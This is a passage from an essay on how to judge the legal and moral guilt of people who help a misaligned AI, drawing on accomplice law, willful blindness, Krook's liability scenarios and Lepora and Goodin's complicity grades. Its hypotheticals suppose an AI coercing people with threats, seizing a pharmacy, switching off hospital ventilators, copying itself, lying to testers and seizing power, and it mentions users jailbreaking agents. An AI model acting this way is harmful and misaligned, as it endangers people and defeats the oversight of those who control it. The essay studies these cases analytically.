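Dependence is harder to judge because there may be no explicit threat. *Does the Stockholm Syndrome affect female sex workers?* points out that people who exploit trafficked women have to feed and shelter them to keep them healthy enough to work. An act that keeps someone alive can look like kindness even when it is part of the control. In the Sardinian study, the number of humiliations and deprivations predicted who developed the syndrome, while the number of violent experiences predicted post-traumatic stress disorder. This suggests that dependence may contribute more to attachment than violence does, though the evidence comes from the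 memories of only 24 people.

The law rarely excuses people because they needed money or a job. For a moral judgment, it helps to ask whether refusing would leave the person worse off than if the AI had never come along. An unemployed man who turns down good wages from an AI is no worse off than before. But if the AI takes over the town's pharmacy and sells him insulin only in return for favors, refusing means losing insulin he could otherwise have bought, and his position is close to that of the technician with the ventilator.

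Attachment alone is not duress. A user who helps a chatbot because she can't bear to lose it may be suffering badly, but nobody has threatened to injure anyone. A real threat is still duress even if the person is fond of the AI. The technician would have had the same five minutes to save his mother if he had grown fond of the AI before it threatened her.

### Signs of real allegiance

Nobody has direct evidence of how people would behave under a dominant AI, so any test for telling appeasement from allegiance has to rely on evidence from cases of kidnapping and abuse. Two such tests seem promising.

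One test is whether the loyalty outlasts the threat. Someone who was only appeasing the AI should stop helping once she is safe, and will often tell investigators what she knows. But she has to believe she is safe, which may take a long time if she thinks a copy of the AI is still running. Loyalty can also persist as a kind of injury. *A Case of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Complicated by Stockholm Syndrome* describes a woman whose ex-husband had stabbed her. Her attachment to him emerged during treatment, as her other symptoms were improving.

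The other test, whether she did more than her safety required, is easy to apply unfairly. *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, a British study, found that some women protected themselves by doing more than their partners demanded. One kept silent to avoid angering her partner while she gradually planned her way out. Porges told NICABM, which trains therapists, that appeasing someone means giving cues that you are "on board", and that this has a "duplicitous aspect". A person who has to convince an AI of her loyalty may therefore need to seem enthusiastic.

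Appeasement works only if the AI notices it, so extra help that the helper thought the AI would never discover is much better evidence of allegiance than anything she did in front of it. Secretly working slowly, withholding a password, or obeying small requests while stalling on dangerous ones is evidence against allegiance. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar strategy in people who hear voices giving them orders, some of whom obey mild commands to avoid severe ones. It also warns that people who obey the mild commands often obey severe ones too, so an employer shouldn't assume that an appeaser will obey only minor requests.

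Patricia Hearst seems to fail both tests. In February 1974 a small armed group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped the 19-year-old heiress, kept her in a closet, beat her and raped her. That April she helped them rob a bank. A month later, while she waited alone in a van, a shop's staff tried to stop two members of the group, and she fired at the shop when she could have driven away. After her arrest in September 1975 she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", according to Today I Found Out's *Is Stockholm Syndrome Actually a Thing?* (2021). Yet a psychiatric evaluation found signs of extreme trauma, and at her trial she said she had acted out of fear. The jury convicted her. President Jimmy Carter later shortened her sentence, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her.

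Even if Hearst's loyalty was real for a time, what her captors did to her in the closet may have produced it. If an AI did something similar to an employee, she might deserve little blame for helping it. Her employer should still take away her access until she has been out of the AI's reach for some time.

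## Whether the law requires knowledge or purpose

Suppose a shopkeeper sells a man bolt cutters, knowing that he will use them to burgle a warehouse. Nobody has threatened the shopkeeper, and he cares only about being paid, not about whether the burglary succeeds. In criminal law he has knowledge, because he is aware that his act assists a crime, but he lacks purpose, because he isn't trying to bring the crime about. Whether he shares the burglar's guilt depends on which of the two the law requires. The same goes for someone who rents a server to an AI that he knows is stealing money, and who cares only about the rent.

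### Two answers from American judges

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known argument for requiring purpose in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Peoni had sold counterfeit bills to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey, and police caught Dorsey trying to pass them. All three knew the bills were fake. Prosecutors said Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession because he knew Regno would probably resell the bills. Hand accepted that an innocent person who took the bills from Dorsey could have sued Peoni for the loss, but he thought criminal guilt required more. He wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and it made no difference to Peoni what happened to the bills once Regno had paid. Hand's test became the usual federal one after the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it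 in *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949).

In *United States v. Falcone*, a case about people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, Hand added that a seller must have a stake in the outcome to be guilty. The sellers won again in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1940, because the evidence showed only that they knew what their customers were making. But the charge was conspiracy, and the justices did not decide whether the sellers might have been guilty of aiding the distilling itself.

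Judge John Parker took the opposite view in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun had sold stolen silverware in New York to a man who planned to take it to pawnshops in the South. Parker wrote that a seller who knows his goods will make a felony possible could refuse to sell them, so he assents to the crime if he sells. Getting full price doesn't excuse him. Parker's example was a man who sells a gun knowing the buyer wants it for a murder.

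*Backun* is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Backun wasn't an indifferent seller, since Parker noted that he wanted Zucker to take the silver out of New York, where nobody would buy it. One of the three judges agreed only with the result. The court also reversed the conviction, because prosecutors hadn't proved the stolen silver was worth the $5,000 the statute required.

The Model Penal Code of 1962 adopted Hand's view. An early draft also covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the final text requires a "purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offense, so the man with the bolt cutters is not an accomplice under the Code.

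### Inferring purpose from knowledge

Sellers rarely admit that they wanted a crime to succeed, so courts that require purpose usually have to infer it. *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California Court of Appeal decision, explains how. Prosecutors charged Louis Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service, with conspiracy to commit prostitution. He admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes, including one who paid for 500 calls a month. He said he knew about her because he had been her client. He also told the police that he tolerated such customers as long as they paid their bills.

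The court agreed that Lauria knew, but it found no evidence that he intended to further the women's business. It listed circumstances in which a judge or jury could infer that intent from knowledge:

- The seller has a stake in the crime. In an English case, a man rented a room to a prostitute at a grossly inflated rate, so a jury could find that he was living on her earnings.
- The goods have no honest use. Casinos are the only likely customers for crooked dice in bulk, and they don't want them for decoration.
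- The quantity makes no sense otherwise, or illegal sales make up much of the business. In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor over 300 times as much morphine as he would normally need.
- The crime is very serious. The court thought that knowledge alone might be enough to convict someone who sold gasoline for Molotov cocktails.

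Lauria charged ordinary prices for an ordinary service, had only nine or ten such customers, and was helping with a misdemeanor, so the court upheld the dismissal of the charge. It left open when knowledge alone could be enough for felonies.

These tests also apply to people who help an AI. Someone who rents a storage unit to an AI agent at the market price shows little sign of purpose, even if he knows that it will hold stolen goods. If he charges ten times the market price, he is probably charging for the risk, and he profits from the crime. A court might then infer purpose, even though he doesn't care whether the AI achieves anything beyond paying him. So a finding of purpose doesn't prove that someone is a committed ally.

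### Rulings since 2014

Federal criminal law has not settled whether an indifferent seller is guilty of aiding a crime he knows the buyer will commit. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) arose from a marijuana deal in which someone fired at buyers who had run off without paying. The Supreme Court held that a person who helps with a drug deal is guilty of aiding the gun offense only if he knew a companion would be armed, and knew early enough to walk away. If he knew this and actively took part anyway, he intended the whole crime. But Justice Elena Kagan expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer will do and doesn't care.

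The timing rule in *Rosemond* matters for people who discover an AI's aim halfway through a job. A driver who learns about a bank robbery the night before and turns up anyway has chosen to take part, but one who learns about it when the robbers are already in his van may have had no realistic chance to quit.

The Court has been more lenient with businesses in civil cases, where victims sue for damages. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that Islamic State used their platforms, but the Court found that they had treated it like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation. It also reasoned that the less help someone gave, the more they must have known about the crime to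 be liable.

Mexico lost a similar suit against American gun manufacturers in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to make follow the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports a more basic problem with the suit, which was that Mexico had not identified the dealers who had supposedly committed the underlying violations.

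The clearest recent example of a court requiring purpose rather than knowledge is the U.S. Supreme Court's copyright decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about customers' piracy over two years. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, either by encouraging customers to infringe or by offering a service with no substantial lawful use. For over 50 years, appeals courts had applied a broader standard that required only knowledge and a material contribution. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks the majority seemingly rejected that standard. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's complaint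 that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", though she agreed that the evidence didn't show the intent needed to hold Cox liable.

The U.S. Supreme Court could have addressed the question again in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) but did not. Members of the religious movement Falun Gong said Cisco had helped the Chinese government torture them by building a surveillance system to track them down. The Court held that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the 1789 Alien Tort Statute, and that a separate law on torture doesn't cover people who aid and abet it. Neither holding depends on what Cisco knew or wanted. Sotomayor's dissent describes allegations that went well beyond knowledge, including that Cisco's marketing promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. If those allegations were true, the plaintiffs might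 have met even a purpose test.

English law has also moved toward requiring intention. Under *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of a second if he had foreseen that a companion might commit it. The UK Supreme Court rejected this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence that the person intended to help with the second crime. But the helper need not want the crime to happen. A judge in *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959) said that someone who deliberately sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he is interested only in the profit, and *Jogee* did not change that.

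### The poison-gas supplier

International courts have disagreed on the same question. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia generally held that someone who knowingly gives substantial help to a war crime is guilty whether or not he shares its aim. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief, because he had not specifically directed the aid he gave Bosnian Serb forces toward their crimes. Less than a year later, a different appeals panel at the tribunal rejected that requirement.

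The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must want the crime itself or only want to make it easier. The treaty requires less when a group acts with a common purpose, because someone who intentionally contributes to the group's crime can be guilty if he knows what the group intends.

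A case from 1946 shows why some lawyers prefer a knowledge rule. A British military court tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to concentration camps, on the charge that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. He denied knowing, but the court convicted him and his deputy, and both were hanged. Zyklon B had a legitimate use, killing lice and other pests, and prosecutors didn't have to show that Tesch wanted anyone to die. Under a strict purpose rule, a supplier like him might go free if the judges believed he cared only about sales.

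### Choosing not to know

A knowledge rule gives people a reason not to find out what their customers are doing. Courts respond by treating willful blindness as knowledge. In the leading American case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. A stranger had offered him $100 to deliver the car. Jewell had noticed the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The appeals court held that a jury could convict him if he was ignorant only because he had made a conscious effort to avoid the truth.

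Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He thought the judge should also have told the jury that it could convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs and didn't actually believe otherwise. Without those conditions, a jury might convict someone who was merely careless.

The Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A company had copied a competitor's fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that willful blindness has two parts:

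1. The person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

A courier who never suspected anything fails the first part, even if most people would have been suspicious. A courier who suspected drugs and told the sender, "Don't tell me what's in it," probably meets both parts. If he suspected drugs but didn't ask, the case is harder to judge, because silence may not count as a deliberate step.

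The usual justification for the doctrine is that choosing not to know is as bad as knowing. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this is only sometimes true. In his view, people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something risky, and a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if he breached that duty seriously enough. Suppose one courier leaves a suspicious package sealed because he is afraid of the sender, and another has set up his business so that nobody tells him what he is carrying. The second has done more to protect himself from blame and will keep carrying whatever people send. Treating both as if they knew would be too harsh on the first.

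The experiments on chosen ignorance support Sarch to some extent, since many people who avoided the facts would apparently have behaved better if someone had told them, which makes them different from people who would have gone ahead anyway. But courts would struggle to find out what a defendant would have done if he had known, and under the current rule they don't have to guess.

Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose. Where the law requires purpose, prosecutors still have to show that the person wanted the crime to succeed, which is difficult if he deliberately avoided learning whether there was a crime.

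### Innocent agents

When a planner uses an innocent agent, as the people who planned Kim Jong-nam's killing may have done, the guilt belongs to the planner. Krook cites the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was not. Archer, who had advised Saunders to poison his wife, was not guilty of the child's murder either, because he had agreed to a different killing. Someone who knowingly helps an AI with one crime is in a similar position to Archer if the AI goes on to commit another.

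A mistaken belief can also protect a person from conviction. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak arranged for a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, and led him to believe that she consented when she did not. A jury convicted both men, but the appeal court quashed Cogan's conviction and upheld Leak's. Krook writes incorrectly that Cogan faced no charge.

### Krook's five scenarios

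Krook asks who would be guilty under English law if an AI agent hired people for a crime. In his first scenario, the agent misunderstands or exceeds a lawful instruction, as in the pyramid scheme. In the second, the user wants the crime and jailbreaks the agent, getting around its safety restrictions. The other three involve a user nobody can identify, a group of users with no leader, and a team of AI agents that instruct one another.

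| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

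The worker's liability always depends on knowledge because English law requires an accessory to know the essential facts that make the principal's act a crime. In Krook's example, an agent hires an instructor to teach a user to shoot. The instructor is liable if the agent mentions that "their human" wants to rob a bank, but if it says nothing, he may just have given a shooting lesson. Willful ignorance may also make him liable if he suspects a crime and decides not to ask. Krook warns that when nobody can identify the user, the police may be tempted to go after the worker because he is the only person they can find.

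Krook counts 20 possible outcomes. A person is clearly liable in one, liability depends on the facts in ten, and no one is liable in nine. This count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is, because five of the nine are entries for the AI itself, which no court could punish. Only four of the 15 outcomes that involve people end without liability. The count also weights every scenario equally, though some may be far more common than others.

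Some of Krook's law is out of date. Krook uses the foresight test from *Chan Wing-siu* to decide whether a criminal user is liable when an agent commits a bigger crime than he asked for, but *Jogee* replaced that test. A user who merely foresaw that the agent might go further is no longer automatically guilty. Krook also says that people who helped with a planned robbery are immune if it never happens, unless they encouraged it. His source is a 2006 report that recommended changing this rule, and Parliament changed it in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Someone in England who gives help believing that a crime will take place can now be guilty even if nobody commits it.

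### When the principal is not a person

An accomplice's guilt normally derives from a crime that someone else committed. This hurt Mexico's case, because it failed to identify any dealers who had broken the law. If a misaligned AI steals money entirely on its own initiative, there may be no one to name as the main offender, because the AI is not a legal person and the law doesn't recognize it as having a guilty mind.

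Krook thinks the worker can still be guilty, because an accessory can be guilty even when the principal is not. English courts have allowed this, as in Leak's case, where the principal, Cogan, was a human being who had done the forbidden act but lacked the guilty mind. But Krook also says that an AI cannot "act" in the legal sense, which would leave no act for the worker to be an accessory to. No court appears to have settled the point.

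Prosecutors might do better to treat the helper as the principal. The law usually needs a separate rule for accomplices because someone else, such as the burglar who uses the bolt cutters, freely chooses to commit the crime. A man who opens a tiger's cage, knowing that the tiger will kill a visitor, can be guilty of murder himself because no other person's choice comes between his act and the death. A court might treat an insider the same way if he gave an AI control of a hospital's ventilators, knowing that it would switch them off. Federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he had done it himself.

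This could make the law stricter toward people who help an AI than toward people who help a human. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits murder if he knowingly causes a death, but he becomes an accomplice to another person's crime only if he has the purpose of promoting it. So an insider who didn't care whether patients died might escape liability as an accomplice if he helped a human murderer, yet be guilty of murder if he helped an AI. The argument works best for someone whose help was decisive, since it would be much harder to say that one of 150 people who mailed phones caused a theft.

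Other offenses don't depend on the AI's status at all:

- A helper may commit a crime himself. Someone who breaks into a computer system, launders money or attends an interview under a false identity can't excuse it by saying that an AI gave the instructions.
- Two people who agree to help an AI commit a crime may be guilty of conspiring with each other, although neither can conspire with the AI.
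- A person who destroys records to obstruct an investigation may be guilty of obstruction, whoever or whatever caused the original harm.

### What Krook would change

Krook's 2026 proposals would make all three groups easier to hold responsible. Users who knew an agent was dangerous would be liable for what it did even if they had taken care, like keepers of dangerous animals under England's Animals Act 1971. Knowingly bypassing an AI's safety restrictions might also become a new offense. Courts could judge an AI company's state of mind by its policies and systems, as Australian courts do, so prosecutors wouldn't have to find one guilty executive. Developers would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, if their agents caused serious harm to society as a whole.

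He considers punishing the AI but rejects the idea. If a court banned one copy of an agent, the user could open a new account and start again. Banning the whole model would punish all the copies that had done nothing wrong.

For hired workers, Krook wants strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty to take reasonable care when working for an AI agent, so that a worker who accepted a huge money transfer without checking would be negligent. The duty of care is the better idea because it would reward workers who check. Strict liability could punish a courier who asked sensible questions and received convincing lies, just as it would punish one who didn't ask. It might make workers more cautious in general, but they can't guard against a plot that no question would have revealed.

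### Trade and indifference

The case for a purpose rule is that ordinary business would be difficult without one. A phone company with millions of customers knows that some of them are criminals. If that knowledge made it an accomplice, it would have to investigate everyone or cut off anybody who attracted a complaint. In Cox's case, that could mean cutting off a whole household because one member had pirated a song. The judges in *Lauria* worried that requiring people to act on every minor offense they knew about would lead to amateur policing and "private officiousness". A purpose rule also reserves the heaviest blame for people who wanted the crime to succeed.

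The case for a knowledge rule is that the victim suffers the same harm whether the helper was eager or indifferent. As Parker argued, the seller could have refused. A purpose rule also excuses people who don't care about the outcome, yet someone who knowingly sells a gun for a murder and doesn't care whether it succeeds is hardly better than someone who hopes it does. An AI may also find very few humans who want it to win, but many who will do what it asks for money. A law that reached only those who shared the AI's aim would then miss most of the people who knowingly helped it.

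Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish knowing about a specific crime from knowing that some customers break the law. Cox knew that some of its customers were infringing, while the man with the bolt cutters knew about one particular burglary. Requiring him to turn away one customer does little damage to trade. A knowledge rule limited to specific crimes and substantial help would cover him but not a cloud company that merely knows some AI agents misbehave. The drafters of the Model Penal Code first proposed something close to this rule.

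New York has another compromise, a lesser crime called criminal facilitation. It covers someone who provides the means for a felony while believing he is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime. The usual offense is a misdemeanor, so an indifferent seller can be guilty of facilitation without being guilty of murder. But the statute refers to helping "a person", so New York would probably have to amend it to cover people who help an AI acting on its own.

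### Does a bigger harm lower the threshold?

*Lauria* suggests that the seriousness of the crime should matter, and New York makes facilitation a more serious offense when the helper believes he is assisting one of the gravest felonies. A seller who refuses to supply gasoline for an attack loses a few dollars, but someone may die if he sells it, so he has less excuse for going ahead.

For an extreme harm, though, this reasoning can require too much caution. Krook mentions a formula that some scholars use for negligence, under which people must take a precaution if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of the precaution. Suppose a worker would lose $50 by refusing to mail a phone that might contribute to a $10 million theft. If his refusal would prevent the theft, he should refuse whenever the chance of it is above 1 in 200,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the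 threshold falls to 1 in 20 billion. Since nobody can rule out a chance that small, he would have to refuse almost every job.

Severe punishment is also a reason to require a guiltier state of mind. A person who faces life in prison for helping with a mass killing should at least have known that he was helping with something of that kind. The size of the harm is therefore a good reason to accept knowledge in place of purpose, but not to accept a vague suspicion. The law can still require a person with suspicions to ask questions, and impose a smaller penalty if he doesn't.

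A helper can be guilty without knowing every detail of the crime. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man guided members of a paramilitary group to a pub, knowing that they planned an attack but not whether they would use guns or a bomb. They threw a bomb, and Britain's highest court upheld his conviction because a bombing was among the crimes he had expected. By that reasoning, a technician who lets an AI into a hospital's systems, expecting it to hurt patients somehow, can't plead that he didn't know which machines it would switch off. If he expected it only to steal billing records, he knowingly helped with a theft but not with a killing.

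## How to weigh different kinds of complicity

A court can only convict the technician or acquit him, but his employer or a friend may also want to know how much he is to blame. Accomplice law doesn't help much with that. If a court finds that a woman aided a burglary, it convicts her of the burglary whether she planned it or just kept watch, though the judge can adjust her sentence. Theologians and philosophers have tried to explain what makes one helper worse than another.

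### Sharing the intention or only assisting

Catholic moralists distinguish formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. The ethicist Albino Barrera notes that this principle is usually credited to the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. Formal cooperators share the wrongdoer's bad intention, which Liguori thought was always sinful. Material cooperators help with the act without sharing the intention, which is sometimes permissible. They still help freely and knowingly, according to *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a teaching text from the National Catholic Bioethics Center.

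Material cooperation can be more or less close to the wrong. Suppose an AI is switching off a hospital's ventilators. A nurse who turns one off because the AI pays her takes part in the act itself (immediate cooperation). A technician who sells the AI a login gives mediate help that is still close to the harm (proximate). An electrician who knows the plan and keeps the AI's data center running gives remote help. Catholic Exchange explains that help is harder to justify the closer it comes to a grave evil, while a proportionate reason may make remote help tolerable.

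This distinction clearly separates a committed ally from someone who knowingly helps for the pay, but is less useful for the other grades. A dupe isn't a material cooperator, because she doesn't know what she is helping. A fellow traveler has talked himself out of the knowledge that the definition requires. *Avoiding Illicit Cooperation with Evil* (2021) finds problems in Liguori's version too, and turns to Thomas Aquinas for cases that don't fit it easily.

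In the thirteenth century, Aquinas asked who besides a thief must repay the victim. *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken* lists nine ways to share in a theft: command, counsel, consent, flattery, receiving, participation, silence, not preventing and not denouncing. Anyone who orders a theft, shelters the thieves or takes part for a share of the loot must always repay. Someone who just advised or praised the thief must repay only if his words probably led to the theft. By this standard, a user who tells a misaligned AI that it is brilliant owes nothing unless the praise probably affected what it did.

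Aquinas also says that once one person has repaid the victim, the others don't have to repay him again. But one person's repayment doesn't reduce the others' blame. If one of the 150 phone buyers repaid the whole $10 million, another buyer who had known about the theft would still be just as much to blame for it.

In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2017) develops Aquinas's list and argues that an accomplice must perform a contributing action, which is always blameworthy. He ranks enabling a harm as worse than facilitating it, and condoning it as the least serious. Enabling a harm means doing something without which it would not have happened as it did, while facilitating it only makes it more likely. Condoning it does neither.

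### From joint wrongdoing to standing nearby

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more detailed scheme. They separate people who commit a wrong together from people who contribute to someone else's wrong. The categories below are theirs, but the examples are invented. For an AI, "plan" can mean just the series of steps it is carrying out.

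| Category | Meaning | Example with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | Same plan, same acts | An insider and an AI plan a theft, and both move money out of the accounts |
| Conspiracy | Making the plan together | A bank clerk helps the AI choose which accounts to rob |
| Co-operation | Same plan, different parts | He passes the identity checks while the AI moves the money |
| Collusion | Joining in secretly | A trader hides the AI's extra copies, and it hides his losses |
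| Collaboration | Following the wrongdoer's plan | A buyer orders the servers on the AI's list, knowing what they are for |
| Connivance | Tacitly assenting, often by looking away | A supervisor sees strange transfers and closes the window |
| Condoning | Forgiving the wrong | A tester catches the AI lying and gives it full marks anyway |
| Consorting | Keeping close company with the wrongdoer | A famous scientist chats with the AI on a weekly show |
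| Contiguity | Being physically close | A guard sits outside the server room while the AI copies itself |
| Complicity simpliciter | Any other knowing contribution | A shopkeeper sells phones that he knows are for the theft |

The people in the first four rows are co-principals, because their actions are part of the wrong itself. The others are at most contributors. Connivance, condoning, consorting and contiguity count as complicity only if they contribute to the harm. The scientist's show contributes to the harm if it persuades viewers to trust the AI with their passwords, but not if nobody watches it.

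One person can fit several categories. If the bank clerk drops out before the theft, she is a co-principal in the planning but only a contributor to the theft. The categories also don't match the three grades of helper. The supervisor who closes the window might be a fellow traveler who has decided the transfers are a glitch, or an ally who wants them to go through.

### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin make blame for complicity depend on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much the helper contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula in symbols:

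CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is complicit blameworthiness. It is "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against the helper but leaves open whether helping was the right thing to do on balance. The other symbols are:

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing, and knew that what they were contributing to was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, RF is zero.
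- CF, the contribution factor, depends on how central the help was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, when it happened, whether the helper shaped the plan, and how actively they responded to it.
- SP, shared purpose, depends on how far the helper's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the helper holds them, and how much they guide what the helper does.

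BF measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Shooting her is worse than making the threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. This distinction makes the formula easier to apply to an AI, because we can judge how bad it was to switch off the ventilators without deciding whether a machine can be blamed.

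Lepora and Goodin define a contribution's centrality as the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If a man mails a phone for the $10 million theft, and each of the other 149 buyers has a two-in-three chance of delivering, his phone is necessary in about 12% of the cases in which the theft succeeds. Contributions also differ in reversibility. If an insider lends an AI a password, the company can cancel it, but nobody can take back the AI's full code and weights once an insider has posted them online.

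Here is the formula with invented numbers. RF and CF run from 0 to 1, BF from 0 to 10, and SP from 0 to 5.

| Helper | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupe | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fellow traveler | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Knows the aim, helps only for pay | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Committed ally | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Fellow traveler who contributes a lot | 0.6 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.4 |
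| Ally who contributes little | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.5 |

When everyone contributes equally, the ally is the most to blame. But a fellow traveler who contributes much more can be more to blame than an ally. A trusted engineer who goes along with the system and signs its safety reviews for a year scores 5.4, while a committed admirer who mails it one spare phone scores 4.5. The dupe scores zero however much she contributes.

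The reversal depends on how much weight we give to shared purpose. If SP ran from 0 to 10 and the admirer scored 8, her total would be 8.5, well above the engineer's. The formula doesn't determine which scale is right. Even if the engineer is more to blame, the admirer may be more dangerous if she gets his job.

### Where the formula breaks down

Multiplying the factors rightly gives no blame to someone whom an AI forces to help at gunpoint, however large the contribution, because their freedom counts as zero. Numbers between zero and one are much less meaningful, because responsibility has no unit. If a helper was 70% free, 70% aware of contributing and 70% aware that it was wrong, multiplying gives an RF of 0.34, but taking the lowest factor gives 0.7, which doubles the blame. A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* calls the framework "a bit clunky"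 but says it should help people think through their options. The framework is best used to check whether a judge is treating similar helpers alike.

A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by the badness of the wrong. An ally who fully shares an AI's aim of stealing billing records gets as many points for her purpose as one who fully shares its aim of killing patients. Shared purpose also barely affects the score when the wrong is catastrophic. If BF is 1,000 and everyone's CF is 0.2, the person who helps for pay scores 200 and the ally 204. Multiplying SP by BF as well would solve both problems, though a judge would still have to choose a weight for that term.

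If CF is zero, the formula still gives RF × SP, so someone who did nothing but hope for the AI's victory could get a positive score. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by counting people as complicit only if they did something that could have contributed. Wanting a misaligned AI to win therefore isn't complicity by itself, though it may reflect badly on a person. The judge has to establish such an act before using the formula.

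Culpable ignorance counts toward responsibility through the two knowledge conditions, which helpers meet if they knew or "could and should have known". A courier who asked sensible questions and got convincing lies could not have known, so his RF is zero. An engineer who left an alarming log unopened could have known. Treating him as if he knew raises his RF from 0.6 to 1, and his score for a year of signed safety reviews from 5.4 to 9, twice that of the admirer with the phone. A value in between seems fairer, depending on how easy it was to check and how strongly he suspected a problem. The judge shouldn't add a penalty for not looking, because RF already includes it.

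The condition about knowing that the act is wrong awkwardly gives some allies the same score as dupes. Someone may understand exactly how an AI will seize power and sincerely believe that it should. If she doesn't know that this is wrong, her RF is zero. The only way to avoid this result is to say that she should have known better. That is easy to argue if the AI plans to kill people, but harder if it plans to govern them kindly without their consent.

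Lepora and Goodin's discount for distance is another weak point because it may count the same probabilities twice. They reduce responsibility for help that comes early in the chain because many chance events and other people's choices may still prevent the harm, but centrality already takes those probabilities into account. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues that having someone else commit a murder does not by itself make a man less to blame than if he had fired the gun himself.

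Ordinary people, too, may give little weight to how distant someone is from the harm. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user left an AI unsupervised and it did harm. Participants gave the developer and the AI similar ratings, although the AI carried out the harmful act. But they may have rated the developer as they did because they assumed it knew more about the risks, not because they ignored distance.

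### Must an accomplice make a difference?

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, ties complicity more closely to the effect of the help. In his view, the help needn't be decisive. If a burglar uses my crowbar, I have contributed to his burglary even if he could have got in through a window. But if my help had no effect on him at all, I only tried to be an accomplice, though trying may still be wrong.

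Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that people can be complicit by giving help that only might have mattered, such as a spare set of tools that a burglar never needs. His main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogations after September 11, 2001. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, and some of it may have come before them. Lawson (2013) starts from Kutz's view and argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they succeed in contributing to it.

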